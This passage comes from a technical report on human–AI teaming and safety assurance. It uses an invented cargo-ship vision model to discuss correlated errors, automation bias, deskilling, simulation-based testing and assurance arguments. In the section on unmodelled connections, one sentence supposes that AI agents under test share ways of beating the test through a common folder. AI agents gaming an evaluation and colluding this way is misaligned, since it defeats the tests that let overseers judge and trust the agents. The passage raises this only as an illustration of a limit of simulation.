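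Researchers still often assume that people and models make errors independently. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) uses a version of this assumption, in which knowing whether the human is right gives no further information about whether the model is right. The paper notes that earlier research on human–AI teams often makes a similar assumption, which can fail badly if the human and the model struggle with the same visual artefacts. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) instead includes the correlation between their errors in its mathematical analysis of when a team can outperform both of its members.

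Data on groups of people suggest how large the effect can be. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) compared how often three people were all wrong about the same item with how often this would happen if their errors were independent. For 10,000 images that 2,571 people had labelled, all three were wrong 39 times as often as independence predicts. The figure was 2.7 times for emotions in film clips and for forecasts of world events.

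Pairs of forecasters were also wrong together 1.15 times as often if they belonged to the same team and could see each other's forecasts. Sharing the same training made no difference. Team membership may not have been random, so something else about the teams could explain the result. The result is still a reason to put a second lookout at the window, away from the officer's screen.

### Lessons from mammography

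In Strigini and colleagues' study, a computer aid marks features on a mammogram that might be cancer, and the reader then decides whether to recall the patient. The aid's designers intended readers to examine the images before looking at the marks. If readers did so, the probability that both the reader and the aid missed a cancer would be the product of their average probabilities of missing one, plus the covariance of those probabilities across cancer cases.

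Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers would keep to this procedure, or that the marks would leave their judgement unchanged. They therefore used a more general formula, which also counts the cancers that the computer marked and the reader dismissed. In the ship's notation, with g(x) as the person's failure rate when the model is right, it is:

Total failure rate = Σ p(x) · [m(x) · h(x) + (1 − m(x)) · g(x)]

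They illustrated it with invented but realistic figures for patients who have cancer:

| Cases | Share in a trial | Share in practice | Computer fails | Reader fails if the computer failed | Reader fails if the computer succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 90% | 7% | 18% | 14% |
| Difficult | 20% | 10% | 41% | 90% | 40% |

Readers would miss 23.5% of these cancers in the trial but 18.9% in practice, only because the mix of cases differs. Similarly, a shipping company that tests mostly in fog has to adjust for how often fog occurs before it quotes a rate for the whole year.

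Suppose the designers could cut the computer's failures to a tenth, but only for one kind of case. Improving it on easy cases, which make up 90% of the work, would lower the overall failure rate in practice from 18.9% to 18.7%. Improving it on difficult cases would lower the rate to 17.1%. Difficult cases offer the larger gain because the difference between h and g, which Strigini and colleagues call the importance index, is 50 percentage points for them. It is only four points for easy cases, where readers do almost as well when the computer fails as when it succeeds.

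Neither improvement helps much, because the computer had correctly marked about three-quarters of the missed cancers in this example. Improving the computer cannot prevent those misses unless readers also change how they respond to its marks. The same problem arises on the ship if an officer dismisses a correct alarm. The joint failure rate excludes such cases, so the company should report them alongside it.

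### How finely to divide the situations

Strigini and colleagues also point out that a class such as "difficult" may contain very different cases. For the ship, suppose the company found the officers' 40% miss rate by counting how many boats they overlooked in fog without the model. A quarter of the encounters in fog are with small boats, and the two kinds of encounter look like this:

| In fog | Share of encounters | Model misses | Officer misses |
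|---|---|---|---|
| Small boats | 25% | 57% | 85% |
| Other vessels | 75% | 1% | 25% |

In fog, the model still misses 15% of vessels on average and the officers 40%, but 12.3% of vessels are now missed by both, instead of 6%. The joint miss rate for all encounters rises from 0.60% to about 1.23%. The company mistakenly used the officers' miss rate for all vessels in fog, when the formula requires their miss rate for vessels that the model had missed. Those are mostly small, and the officers miss 82% of them.

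Dividing the encounters more finely would solve this problem, but it would leave fewer encounters in each group to estimate a rate from. The company could instead record how officers do on the boats that the model actually missed. This gives the right h for fog as a whole, as long as the mix of boats stays the same.

### When officers rely on the model

Reliance is the degree to which a person acts on a model's output without checking it. Some reliance is needed for the model to be useful, since an officer who checked everything as if the model weren't there would gain little from it. Automation bias is excessive reliance, as when an officer treats a screen with no detections as proof that the sea is empty.

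Suppose officers who are used to the model look out less, and now miss 60% of the boats the model misses in fog and 5% of those it misses in clear air. The joint miss rate rises from 0.60% to about 0.92%, although the model is as good as before. Officer and model together still miss fewer boats than an officer working without the model, who misses 4.9%. Reliance becomes dangerous if the company has already relaxed other precautions because it expected the model to reduce misses further, for instance by removing a lookout because it believed the joint rate was 0.10%.

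Readers of mammograms show similar effects. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, found that readers who used a computer aid tended to overlook cancers it had left unmarked more often than readers without it. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed a study in which 50 readers had interpreted 180 mammograms with and without such an aid. The aid had almost no effect on average, but it helped weaker readers on easier cancers and hindered the best readers on difficult ones. A shipping company that averages results across its officers could overlook the same pattern.

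People can also pick up a model's errors. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time, and a neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

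New participants then gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change their minds. Before they saw any of the network's answers, they had chosen "sad" 49.9% of the time. Their initial answers were "sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of trials with the network and 61.4% in the last. In a comparison group that saw other people's answers instead, the bias didn't grow.

The network exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct labels, it was 96% accurate and almost unbiased. The loop could also occur at sea, although judging faces in half a second is very different from keeping watch on a ship, and people did improve when they worked with an accurate system. If the supplier's hand-labelled images have trained the model not to report faint boats, officers who see this may start to ignore those boats too. The officers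 and the model would then miss more of the same boats.

### What laboratory studies found

The best-known summary of experiments on human–AI teams, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the teams did better than humans alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations.

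The result depended on who was better to begin with. If humans beat the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but if the AI beat humans, adding a human made things worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same procedure and an AI with 73% accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
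| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation, which they didn't test directly, is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If they're right, the watch officer may be least able to correct the model in fog, when the officer's own sight is poorest.

Explanations and confidence scores, which designers often add to help users decide when to trust an AI, made no significant difference. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Only three experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the task, and their average result was positive but far from conclusive.

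The AI in these experiments is out of date, since it all dates from 2023 or earlier. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) make a newer criticism, about how the experiments treated participants, in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They went back to the 74 papers behind the summary and found that the typical study lasted one session, with 30 decisions, no practice and no feedback on whether participants had been right.

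Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. With feedback, the combination did slightly better than the better partner alone (g = 0.12), and without it the combination did worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). No study assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies might explain the pattern. Berger and colleagues say experiments that vary feedback directly are still needed.

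### Why short studies can mislead about reliance

A participant who makes 30 decisions without feedback cannot learn where the model fails, so a short study of this kind may make people look worse at using AI than they would be after a month. Berger and colleagues emphasise this error, but a short study can also make people look better than they would be after a month.

Complacency takes time to develop. An officer in a one-day trial knows that somebody is watching, expects something to happen, and hasn't yet seen the model get 300 turns right. Glickman and Sharot's participants had hardly changed by the end of the first block, so a study that stopped there would have reported almost no effect.

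Trials also contain more failures than normal use. In breast screening, fewer than 1% of patients have cancer, so researchers add more cancers to finish a trial in reasonable time, and Strigini and colleagues warn that this may alter how readers behave. A ship trial in which a boat appeared out of the fog every ten minutes could have the same effect. An officer who sees the model miss one boat in seven during the morning will probably watch the sea closely in the afternoon.

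Feedback at sea is poor as well. If the model and the officer both miss a boat and it passes 200 metres away, nobody learns of the miss. The officer sees only correct reports, false alarms and the occasional miss that somebody noticed, so the model seems more reliable than it is. More time at sea may therefore increase officers' confidence in the model without improving their judgement of when it fails. The experiments that Berger and colleagues analysed can't show how these effects balance on a real bridge. In *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, Wilson, Natali and colleagues (2025) also found comparatively few studies that follow such decisions in real clinics.

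### Loss of skill

Reliance affects how people work while the model is on. They may also lose the ability to work without it, which matters on the ship because its officers have to navigate without the model in the thickest fog.

The most often cited evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out these growths. They looked only at procedures that 19 experienced doctors did without the AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

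The fall is large, but the AI may not have caused it. Patients before and after differed in sex and in how many were sedated, and Zhou doubts that the statistical adjustments removed every difference. The study also didn't report how long the doctors spent searching. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382 when those with AI are included, so the doctors may just have been busier. He also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests their habits may have changed instead. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study and calls it an early signal.

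A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
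|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise for inexperienced doctors while they used the AI was statistically significant. The uncertainty range for experienced doctors includes a modest loss but probably not one as large as in Poland, although the different measures limit this comparison. Some inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase, and they had also gained a year or more of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss.

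The two studies also differed in whether the doctors were still using AI. The Polish doctors used it on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a drop may occur while doctors are using AI and fade after they stop. A watch officer is like the Polish doctors, with the model available on most watches but not when the fog thickens.

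### A trial in which the combination did better

The strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together is MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial published in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI assigned each mammogram to one radiologist or two and helped them detect cancers.

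The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. Some of these are new, but others are cancers that everyone missed, so the measure is close to a joint failure rate for the whole screening service. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (roughly 82 cancers) and 1.76 without it (roughly 93). The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no worse, and it did. The 12% reduction is encouraging, but a difference of 11 cancers is too small to prove that AI lowers the rate.

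Other results favour the AI more clearly. The summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that ordinary screening detected 73.8% of cancers, while AI-supported screening detected significantly more and gave radiologists less to read. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

MASAI doesn't contradict Vaccaro and colleagues, because it compared the new arrangement with two radiologists and never tested the AI alone. It also divided the work instead of asking a person to approve or reject every suggestion. The ship could similarly add a second lookout only when the risk is high. A visibility meter should trigger the request for a lookout instead of the vision model, because overlooking a boat gives the model no basis for a request. If the lookout spotted half of the boats in fog that the model and a complacent officer both missed, the joint miss rate would fall from 0.92%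 to 0.47%, with the second lookout needed in a tenth of encounters.

AI that helps doctors in trials may not help them in ordinary work. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials of colonoscopy in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of procedures with AI and 36.7% without. When her own hospital tried a system for three months, doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of procedures with AI and 41.8% without, and the hospital stopped using the system.

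### Measuring the pair on the ship

The shipping company can't take its officers' miss rates from studies of mammography or colonoscopy. It has to measure the officers who will stand the watches as they work with the model, separately for each kind of situation, and for long enough that their habits settle.

The company can't use its ordinary logs to count the boats that both the model and the officer missed, because the logs record only what the model reported and what the officer noticed. It needs a third source of data that depends on neither. It could hire a small boat that records its own position and have it approach the ship, keeping a safe distance, in fog and in clear air, with the master ready to intervene. Coastal radar can help with larger vessels. The logs are still useful for estimating p(x), for example how many hours the ship spends in fog.

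Measuring how often officers overlook the boats that the model misses is slow when the model rarely misses one. If the model misses 15% of boats in fog, the company needs about 670 approaches in fog to see how officers respond to 100 misses. If officers overlook 40 of those 100 boats, their true rate of overlooking boats the model misses could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 50%.

A shortcut would be to switch off the model's reports at random and see whether the officer spots the boat. This measures how officers respond to a silent screen, but it underestimates h because most of the hidden reports are of boats that are easy to see. A better shortcut is to collect recordings of boats that the model really missed and replay them on a bridge simulator, although officers may be more alert there than at sea.

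To separate reliance from loss of skill, the company should test the same officers in similar conditions at different times. This illustrative set of results is for boats in fog of the kind that the model misses:

| When | Model | Officers miss | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before installation | Off | 40% | The starting point |
| First month | On | 45% | Little reliance so far |
| After a year | On | 60% | Reliance, loss of skill or both |
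| After a year | Off | 42% | Skill is mostly intact, so the problem is reliance |

If the last figure had been 58%, the officers would need practice without the model. At 42%, more practice would help little, and the company should examine the screen, the number of false alarms and the officers' other duties. Either way, it should also check individual results, since the average may hide a good officer whom the model has made worse.

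Finding out why officers stop looking out takes observation as well as numbers. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes research that combined statistics and experiments with observation of people reading mammograms at work. On the ship, an observer might find that officers write up the log whenever the screen is empty, because the company wants it finished before the watch ends. The company could then move the paperwork to another time and measure again after a few months, or sooner if the supplier changes the model.

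## Predicting emergent behaviour by simulation and experiment

The shipping company can hire a boat and measure how its officers and the vision model cope with it. It can't arrange every combination of fog, traffic and tired officers that the ship will meet, so it needs predictions for the rest. Odd Ivar Haugen writes that emergent behaviour is a function of the CESM quadruple (composition, environment, structure and mechanisms), but he gives no rule for computing that function, so the quadruple doesn't supply those predictions.

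The two ways to work out the result are to run a trial with the real ship and to build an executable model, a program that repeatedly calculates the system's next state from its present one. The model needs numbers that the ship's CESM table lacks, such as how detection range falls with visibility, how much officers' response times vary, and how the ship turns at each speed.

### Weak and strong emergence

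In *Weak Emergence*, Mark Bedau (1997) explains why running the model may be unavoidable. He calls a large-scale property weakly emergent if it follows from the rules that govern the parts, together with the starting point and any outside influences, but can be derived only by simulation. His example is the Game of Life, played on a grid of live and dead cells. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. These rules determine whether the R pentomino, a pattern of five live cells, grows for ever, but Bedau knew of no way to find out except to run the game. (The pattern stops growing after 1,103 steps.) He adds that even a being with unlimited powers of calculation would have to simulate, though it could do so faster.

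A strongly emergent property has power over the parts that does not come from anything the parts do. Bedau calls this "uncomfortably like magic", and found that defenders of strong emergence kept citing the same decades-old papers. Engineers also have a practical reason to avoid the idea, because if the ship's safety were strongly emergent, no model of the ship's parts could predict it.

Blom and colleagues nevertheless give an airline's safety culture as an example, partly because simulation has not revealed its causes. That may only mean that nobody has modelled the people well enough. The shipping company doesn't yet know how to simulate its own safety culture either, so it can audit it instead.

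Some unexpected behaviour can be found without a simulation. Simple arithmetic reveals the collision at 15 knots, so it is what Bedau later called resultant. The company should do all such calculations first. It needs a simulation when reports flicker, the officer waits for them to settle, and a ferry starts to react to the delay.

A simulation also produces far more detail than anyone can use. Berenstain argues in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that a weakly emergent property must also be compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than the full list of details captures it. By the same test, a log of every position in 10,000 simulated encounters becomes a finding only when engineers can reduce it to a short description, such as "the ship turns late when officers change over in drizzle".

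### What simulation can find

Blom and colleagues describe a case in which simulation overturned an earlier safety assessment. Aircraft were to cross a runway while others took off from it, and an alarm would warn the air traffic controller of a conflict. Analysts using fault trees and event trees, which diagram how failures lead to an accident, expected the alarm to reduce the risk significantly. But a simulation of the pilots, controller and equipment over time showed little benefit. Usually a pilot saw the other aircraft and began to respond before the controller could pass on the warning. When neither pilot saw the other aircraft, the warning often came too late.

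The method was Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs the same situation many times with random variations. If C of N runs end in a crash, the estimated probability of a crash is C/N. The analyst does not have to list the sequences of events beforehand, and can replay the runs that ended badly to see what led to them. For the cargo ship, the computer might start a run with a boat half a nautical mile ahead, then draw the visibility, the officer's response time and the turning time from measured values.

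A good simulation must also allow the people and machines in it to have different information about the situation. Blom and colleagues report a study in which the sub-model that captured the most hazards, 41.4% of them, represents agents whose pictures of the situation differ without their being able to notice. Sub-models of technical modes and failures captured 19.9%, and those of basic human errors 18.0%. For example, a pilot told to climb to 31,000 feet hears 32,000 and enters that in the flight computer. The computer's setting matches what the pilot heard, and the controller discovers the error only when the aircraft fails to level off. A ship simulation that gives everybody the true position of every boat can't produce accidents of this kind.

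Accidents are too rare for simple simulation to capture. In aviation, pilots and controllers act 10 to 100 times per flight hour, while mid-air collisions happen about once in a billion flight hours. Simulator trials with real pilots can show how people use a new procedure in ordinary conditions, but they can't establish whether it is safe. Pilots did well in trials of a scheme in which aircraft keep themselves apart without a controller, but experts continued to disagree about its safety.

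An analyst can estimate how often an accident will happen with less simulation by dividing the path to it into stages, estimating the chance of reaching each stage from the one before, and multiplying these chances. In the ship example, which uses invented figures, a boat that doesn't move away is dead ahead once every 4,000 hours, and the ship hits it in 3% of these encounters. A simulation of ordinary sailing would need about 133,000 hours to produce one collision, but 10,000 runs that start with the boat already ahead would produce about 300. The 4,000-hour figure comes from records of boats in those waters, so extra runs won't correct an error in it.

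### Choosing what to test

Somebody has to choose the conditions for each run. A common habit is to start from an easy reference case and change one factor at a time, which makes results simple to interpret but never combines two difficulties. Haugen and Ghaderi, in *Modelling and Simulation of Detection Rates of Emergent Behaviours*, examined a company that tested an underwater vehicle in this way. (Rune André Haugen, an engineer at the Norwegian firm Kongsberg, is not the Haugen who works at DNV.) Of its 320 test runs, 245 repeated the reference case. They estimated the chance that a run would reveal at least one of four known kinds of unwanted behaviour:

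| Test plan | Chance per run |
|---|---|
| Change one factor at a time | 3% |
| Run all 16 combinations of four factors equally often | 37% |
| Run only the worst combination | 89% |

The ranking is more reliable than the numbers. Experts at the company supplied many of the probabilities, and if the four behaviours are independent, as the paper assumes, its own figures for them give about 82% for the last plan. The last plan also works only for problems that somebody already knows about, because an engineer needs that knowledge to identify the worst combination.

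A designed experiment is a compromise between these plans. The tester chooses a small set of runs, called an orthogonal array, in which each setting of one factor appears equally often with each setting of every other factor. Regression, a statistical method for fitting trends, then estimates how much each factor changes the result. *Detection of Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior Considering Operational Factors* (Haugen, Kokkula and colleagues, 2025) tries this on Kongsberg's simulator of an autonomous vessel. A run failed if the vessel didn't find another vessel that was in distress.

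They began with 12 factors at two settings each:

- Six described the situation: wind, wave height, visibility, and the other vessel's position, heading and speed.
- Six described equipment, tactics and the target: search range, camera angle, camera resolution, satellite positioning, an observation manoeuvre, and the size of the vessel in distress.

Sixteen screening runs suggested that half of the 12 factors mattered. After talking to the company's experts, the team kept the six that described the situation, gave each five settings, and ran 25 combinations at each of two camera resolutions. It then tested more closely around points where the experts were unsure what would happen.

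| Test | Low-resolution camera | High-resolution camera |
|---|---|---|
| Second screening | 1 failure in 25 runs | 7 failures in 25 runs |
| Closer tests around one suspect point | 1 in 8 | 6 in 8 |
| All combinations of two settings around that point | – | 40 in 64 |

The sharper camera did much worse, which would be hard to predict from its specification. The team was mapping the conditions under which the vessel failed and did not look for the cause. It used 259 runs in all, whereas testing every combination would have taken 52,315. The team thinks that changing one factor at a time from the default case would have found none of the failures.

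The team saved some runs by assuming that effects involving three or more factors at once were unlikely to matter. The 64-run test showed that these effects did matter, and the eight-run test could not have separated them. Haugen and colleagues therefore recommend the method for systems that are not safety-critical, when resources are limited. A shipping company could still use it to look for problems, but shouldn't offer a clean result as proof of safety.

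The low-resolution camera's single failure in the closer tests also deserved more attention. When the team moved the factors by 0.08% of their ranges in eight combinations, every run still failed, and at 0.16% every run succeeded. If the failure region were that narrow in every direction, a few hundred tests would almost never hit it by chance. So either there are many such regions, or this one extends in directions the team didn't test, or the simulator behaves oddly at those exact values. The team recommended no changes for this camera. An assessor would want to know which explanation is right before accepting the same conclusion for the cargo ship.

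### Hazards that need three things at once

Suppose the shipping company chooses eight factors for its own tests: visibility, boat size, drift, waves, height of the sun, traffic, hours on watch and recent false alarms. With three settings each, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. If each encounter on a bridge simulator with a real officer takes four minutes, running every combination once would take about 437 hours.

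An orthogonal array of 27 runs takes less than two hours and includes every pair of settings three times. But it can miss a collision that happens only when the mist is thickest, the boat is the smallest and the officer is in the last hour of a watch. Any three factors have 27 combinations of settings, and with eight factors in the array, some groups of three always have only nine of their combinations tested. If mist, boat size and hour of watch are such a group, and the dangerous combination is among the 18 left out, all 27 runs succeed and the company doesn't discover the danger.

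An analyst who suspects those three factors can arrange the array to include all their combinations, but can't do this for groups of factors that nobody suspects. Choosing 27 of the 6,561 combinations at random would miss this hazard 36% of the time. An array of 81 runs can cover every combination of three settings, but may miss a hazard that needs four. The officer may also respond well in a run that includes the hazardous combination, so the company has to repeat runs before it can support a failure rate.

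### What a learned component adds

Regression estimates results between tested points by assuming that results change gradually. That is usually reasonable for a rudder, but a trained network's output can change abruptly when its input hardly changes. The vision model might detect a boat at 0.6 and 0.5 nautical miles but miss it at 0.55, because a wave covers part of the bow and the score drops below the alarm threshold. The company should therefore repeat some tests with small changes that should not affect the result, such as a slightly brighter image or a camera tilted by half a degree. If the result often flips, the company should treat the conditions between its test points as untested.

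The simulated images may also differ from real ones in ways that affect the model's output but would not affect a person's judgement. Simulated fog can be smoother than real fog, or leave the edge of a hull too sharp. Kongsberg calibrated its simulator against tests at sea, and Haugen and colleagues consider it a good representation of how the vessel moves. But simulating movement accurately gives no assurance that a trained network will respond to simulated fog as it would to real fog. To test this, the company could record 200 real approaches in mist, rebuild each in the simulator, and compare the model's results for each pair.

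Blom and colleagues describe a procedure for dealing with such differences between the simulation and reality. The analyst lists them, estimates the size of each, finds out how strongly each affects the predicted risk, and combines the effects. Suppose the simulator uses the earlier failure rates, and the simulated ship fails in about 2.1% of approaches. If the vision model really misses two boats in 100 instead of one, the ship's failure rate rises to 3.1%, which is over the company's limit. If the navigation system's failures double instead, it rises to only 2.2%. So the company should pay for better images before it improves its model of the rudder.

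Officers are harder still to simulate, because real ones adapt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. Suppose the company makes officers fill in a short form whenever they reject a proposed turn. A simulated officer with a fixed error rate would reject as many turns as before, so the simulation would show no harm from the form. The company has to use error rates measured with the form in place, and measure them again once officers are used to it.

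### Can language models stand in for people?

Instead of using the fixed error rate, researchers can describe a person and a situation to a language model and ask what that person would do, thousands of times a day. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for such simulated participants.

Language models have predicted human responses well in some studies. In one project, researchers interviewed 1,000 people and built a simulation of each from the transcript. The simulations predicted the people's answers to a social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. In 2025, Cui and colleagues repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with language models in place of human participants, and reproduced up to 81% of the original main effects.

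But the models also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A model with both of those scores would report an effect about equally often whether or not it existed. The models also tended to exaggerate real effects. If the company used such a model to test whether a new alarm sound helps officers, the result would probably show that it does.

*Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) reports that simulated people also answer differently if the researcher changes the wording of a question, the order of the options or the description of the person. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a "hyper-accuracy distortion" in an early attempt to repeat classic experiments, where simulated people gave more accurate answers than real people do. Simulated people also never get tired, which is a serious defect in a study of officers at four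 in the morning, though some researchers see it as an advantage because it allows longer questionnaires.

Keeping watch poses a more basic problem, because somebody has to describe the scene to the language model in words. Whether the simulated officer can see the boat then depends on whether the description mentions its faint grey hull. Models that accept images avoid this step, but the simulation would then depend on the model's image recognition instead of the officer's eyesight. None of the studies that Hullman and colleagues discuss shows that a language model can predict how often a person will overlook something after three quiet hours.

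Hullman and colleagues distinguish two better uses. One is to explore a design before testing it on people. The company could show draft alarm messages to simulated officers, look for wording they interpret in different ways, and then try the improved messages on real officers. The other is statistical calibration, which combines many simulated answers with a smaller number from people. Suppose simulated officers reject a plainly wrong turn in 96% of 2,000 written scenarios. In a random sample of 200 of these, real officers reject it in 91% and simulated officers in 97%. Subtracting the six-point difference from 96% gives an estimate of 90% for real officers across all 2,000. The correction depends on how well the sample matches the conditions of interest, so 200 answers from rested officers at a desk can't correct a prediction about tired officers on the bridge.

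### Connections that nobody modelled

A simulation can't reveal an interaction between parts that its builders left unconnected. Suppose a company tests 1,000 AI agents and simulates them as isolated from one another, but the real agents can all write to a shared folder and use it to pass on ways of beating the test. In Bunge's terms, the simulation has the right composition (the agents) but the wrong structure (the connections between them). Running it more times would not reveal the sharing, because the agents are isolated in every run.

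Careful development does not rule out emergent behaviour. *How to Extend the Abstraction Refinement Model for Systems with Emergent Behavior?* (Ailane, Knieke and Rausch, 2022) starts from a method in which each stage of a software project may allow only behaviour that the previous stage allowed. A system developed this way from requirements to finished code should never behave unexpectedly, but real systems still do. Ailane and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that whatever a model leaves out doesn't happen. They propose treating every model as incomplete, watching the running system, and adding the behaviour they observe to the specification. Their argument is formal, and they have not yet tested the proposal on a real project.

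The ship could have hidden connections too. Suppose officers on the company's ten ships share a group chat and tell one another which alarms they can ignore. No diagram shows the chat, but one officer's bad habit can spread through it to every bridge, so ten ships with good records aren't ten independent pieces of evidence. The analyst can look for hidden connections by recording the traffic on the ship's network and comparing it with the control structure, but would have to ask the officers to learn about the chat.

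### When prediction fails

The company can keep the ship out of conditions in which it can't predict what the ship will do. Haugen and colleagues suggest limiting the use of the high-resolution camera in this way. The crew could rely on it to find a vessel up to four kilometres from the reported position in some combinations of weather and target, but only up to two kilometres in others. In all other conditions, the ship could switch to the low-resolution camera.

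Such limits work only if the crew can tell when the ship has reached them. Wind and visibility are easy to measure, but rescuers may not know a distressed vessel's heading and speed unless the distress call included them. The cargo ship's limit can be based on a visibility meter and, to allow for the meter's errors, set somewhat above the visibility at which tests began to fail. A rule that the ship may sail only when no small boats are about would be useless without a reliable way to detect them.

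The company can also have the ship slow down in mist, which leaves more time to recover from mistakes that nobody foresaw. At 10 knots, the ship has 180 seconds after a detection at half a nautical mile, and three of the earlier invented scenarios needed between 185 and 210. At 8 knots, it would have 225 seconds, enough for all three, even if the analyst had never thought of any of them. Each passage through mist would take 25% longer, and the crew would have to check that the ship still comes clear in 90 seconds at the lower speed.

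Extra time doesn't help if neither the model nor the officer sees the boat. The ship needs another way to detect it, such as a radar that can pick up small hulls, or a second lookout. The ship also needs a safer response when the officer doesn't answer a proposed turn. At present it holds its course, but it could slow down instead. A ferry following close behind might not expect that, so the company should test the change in the simulator, with the ferry included, before installing it.

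## Building the assurance case from the system model

The shipping company now has a model of its ship, a list of loss scenarios, and results from trials and simulations. It still has to connect these to the claim that the ship can navigate safely in mist, in a form that an insurer or a watch officer can check and dispute.

### The parts of an argument

Many assurance cases follow an idea from the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who studied how people argue outside mathematics. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), he divided an argument into six parts. Here they are for one of the company's smaller claims, with invented numbers as before:

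- Claim: the vision model reports boats in mist by the time they are half a nautical mile away.
- Data, the facts behind the claim: it did so in 992 of 1,000 test approaches.
- Warrant, the rule that leads from the data to the claim: the model will do as well at sea as in the tests if the boats and the weather are alike.
- Backing, the support for the warrant: traffic and weather records from the ship's route match the test plan.
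- Qualifier, the strength of the claim: in at least 99 of 100 approaches.
- Rebuttal, the circumstances in which the claim fails: the boat is drifting and leaves no wake.

People who quote a test score usually give only the claim and the data. An assessor should also ask for the warrant, backing, qualifier and rebuttal, because here the rebuttal shows that the claim is false for drifting boats even though the test result is correct.

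Toulmin also separated the features that good arguments share in every field from those that depend on the subject. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024) applies this distinction to DNV's work. The cases for a ship's hull and for its navigation system can have the same layout, but judging the evidence about the steel requires a structural engineer.

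Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, calls Toulmin's influence unfortunate. Logic separates reasoning from subject matter, so a reviewer who accepts A, and accepts that A implies B, must accept B whatever A and B stand for. Toulmin was concerned with disputes in areas such as ethics, where people may not agree on the premises, and he gave up this separation.

An assurance case includes both calculations and expert judgments. Anyone who can do arithmetic can check how the company derives an accident rate from a failure rate, but only people who know cameras and boats can judge whether the tests resemble conditions at sea. The company should present the two separately, so that readers don't take a correct calculation as evidence that the tests were realistic.

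### Two notations

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. The most widely used notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came from the University of York in the 1990s. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) lists its core elements. A *goal* is a claim, a *strategy* describes how smaller goals support a larger one, and a *solution* points to evidence. Other elements record *context*, *assumptions* and *justifications*. Engineers can also mark a goal as undeveloped to show that nobody has argued for it yet.

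Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the British firm Adelard, is similar to GSN. According to Rushby, the diagrams differ mainly in their shapes and the direction of their arrows, but CAE puts more weight on explaining why each step is justified, while GSN emphasises the structure of the whole. The text beside a single step in CAE can be quite long.

That text matters most for a learned component, whichever notation the company chooses. The core GSN elements include a justification but no rebuttal, so a diagram can leave out the drifting boats. McGeorge and Glomsrud insist on the justification and hold that the conclusion's validity is undefined without one. They also advise using arguments only to argue, and putting project plans and system descriptions in other documents that the case can refer to.

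### From the system model to the argument

The CESM model is one of those documents. Each of its four elements supplies something that the argument needs:

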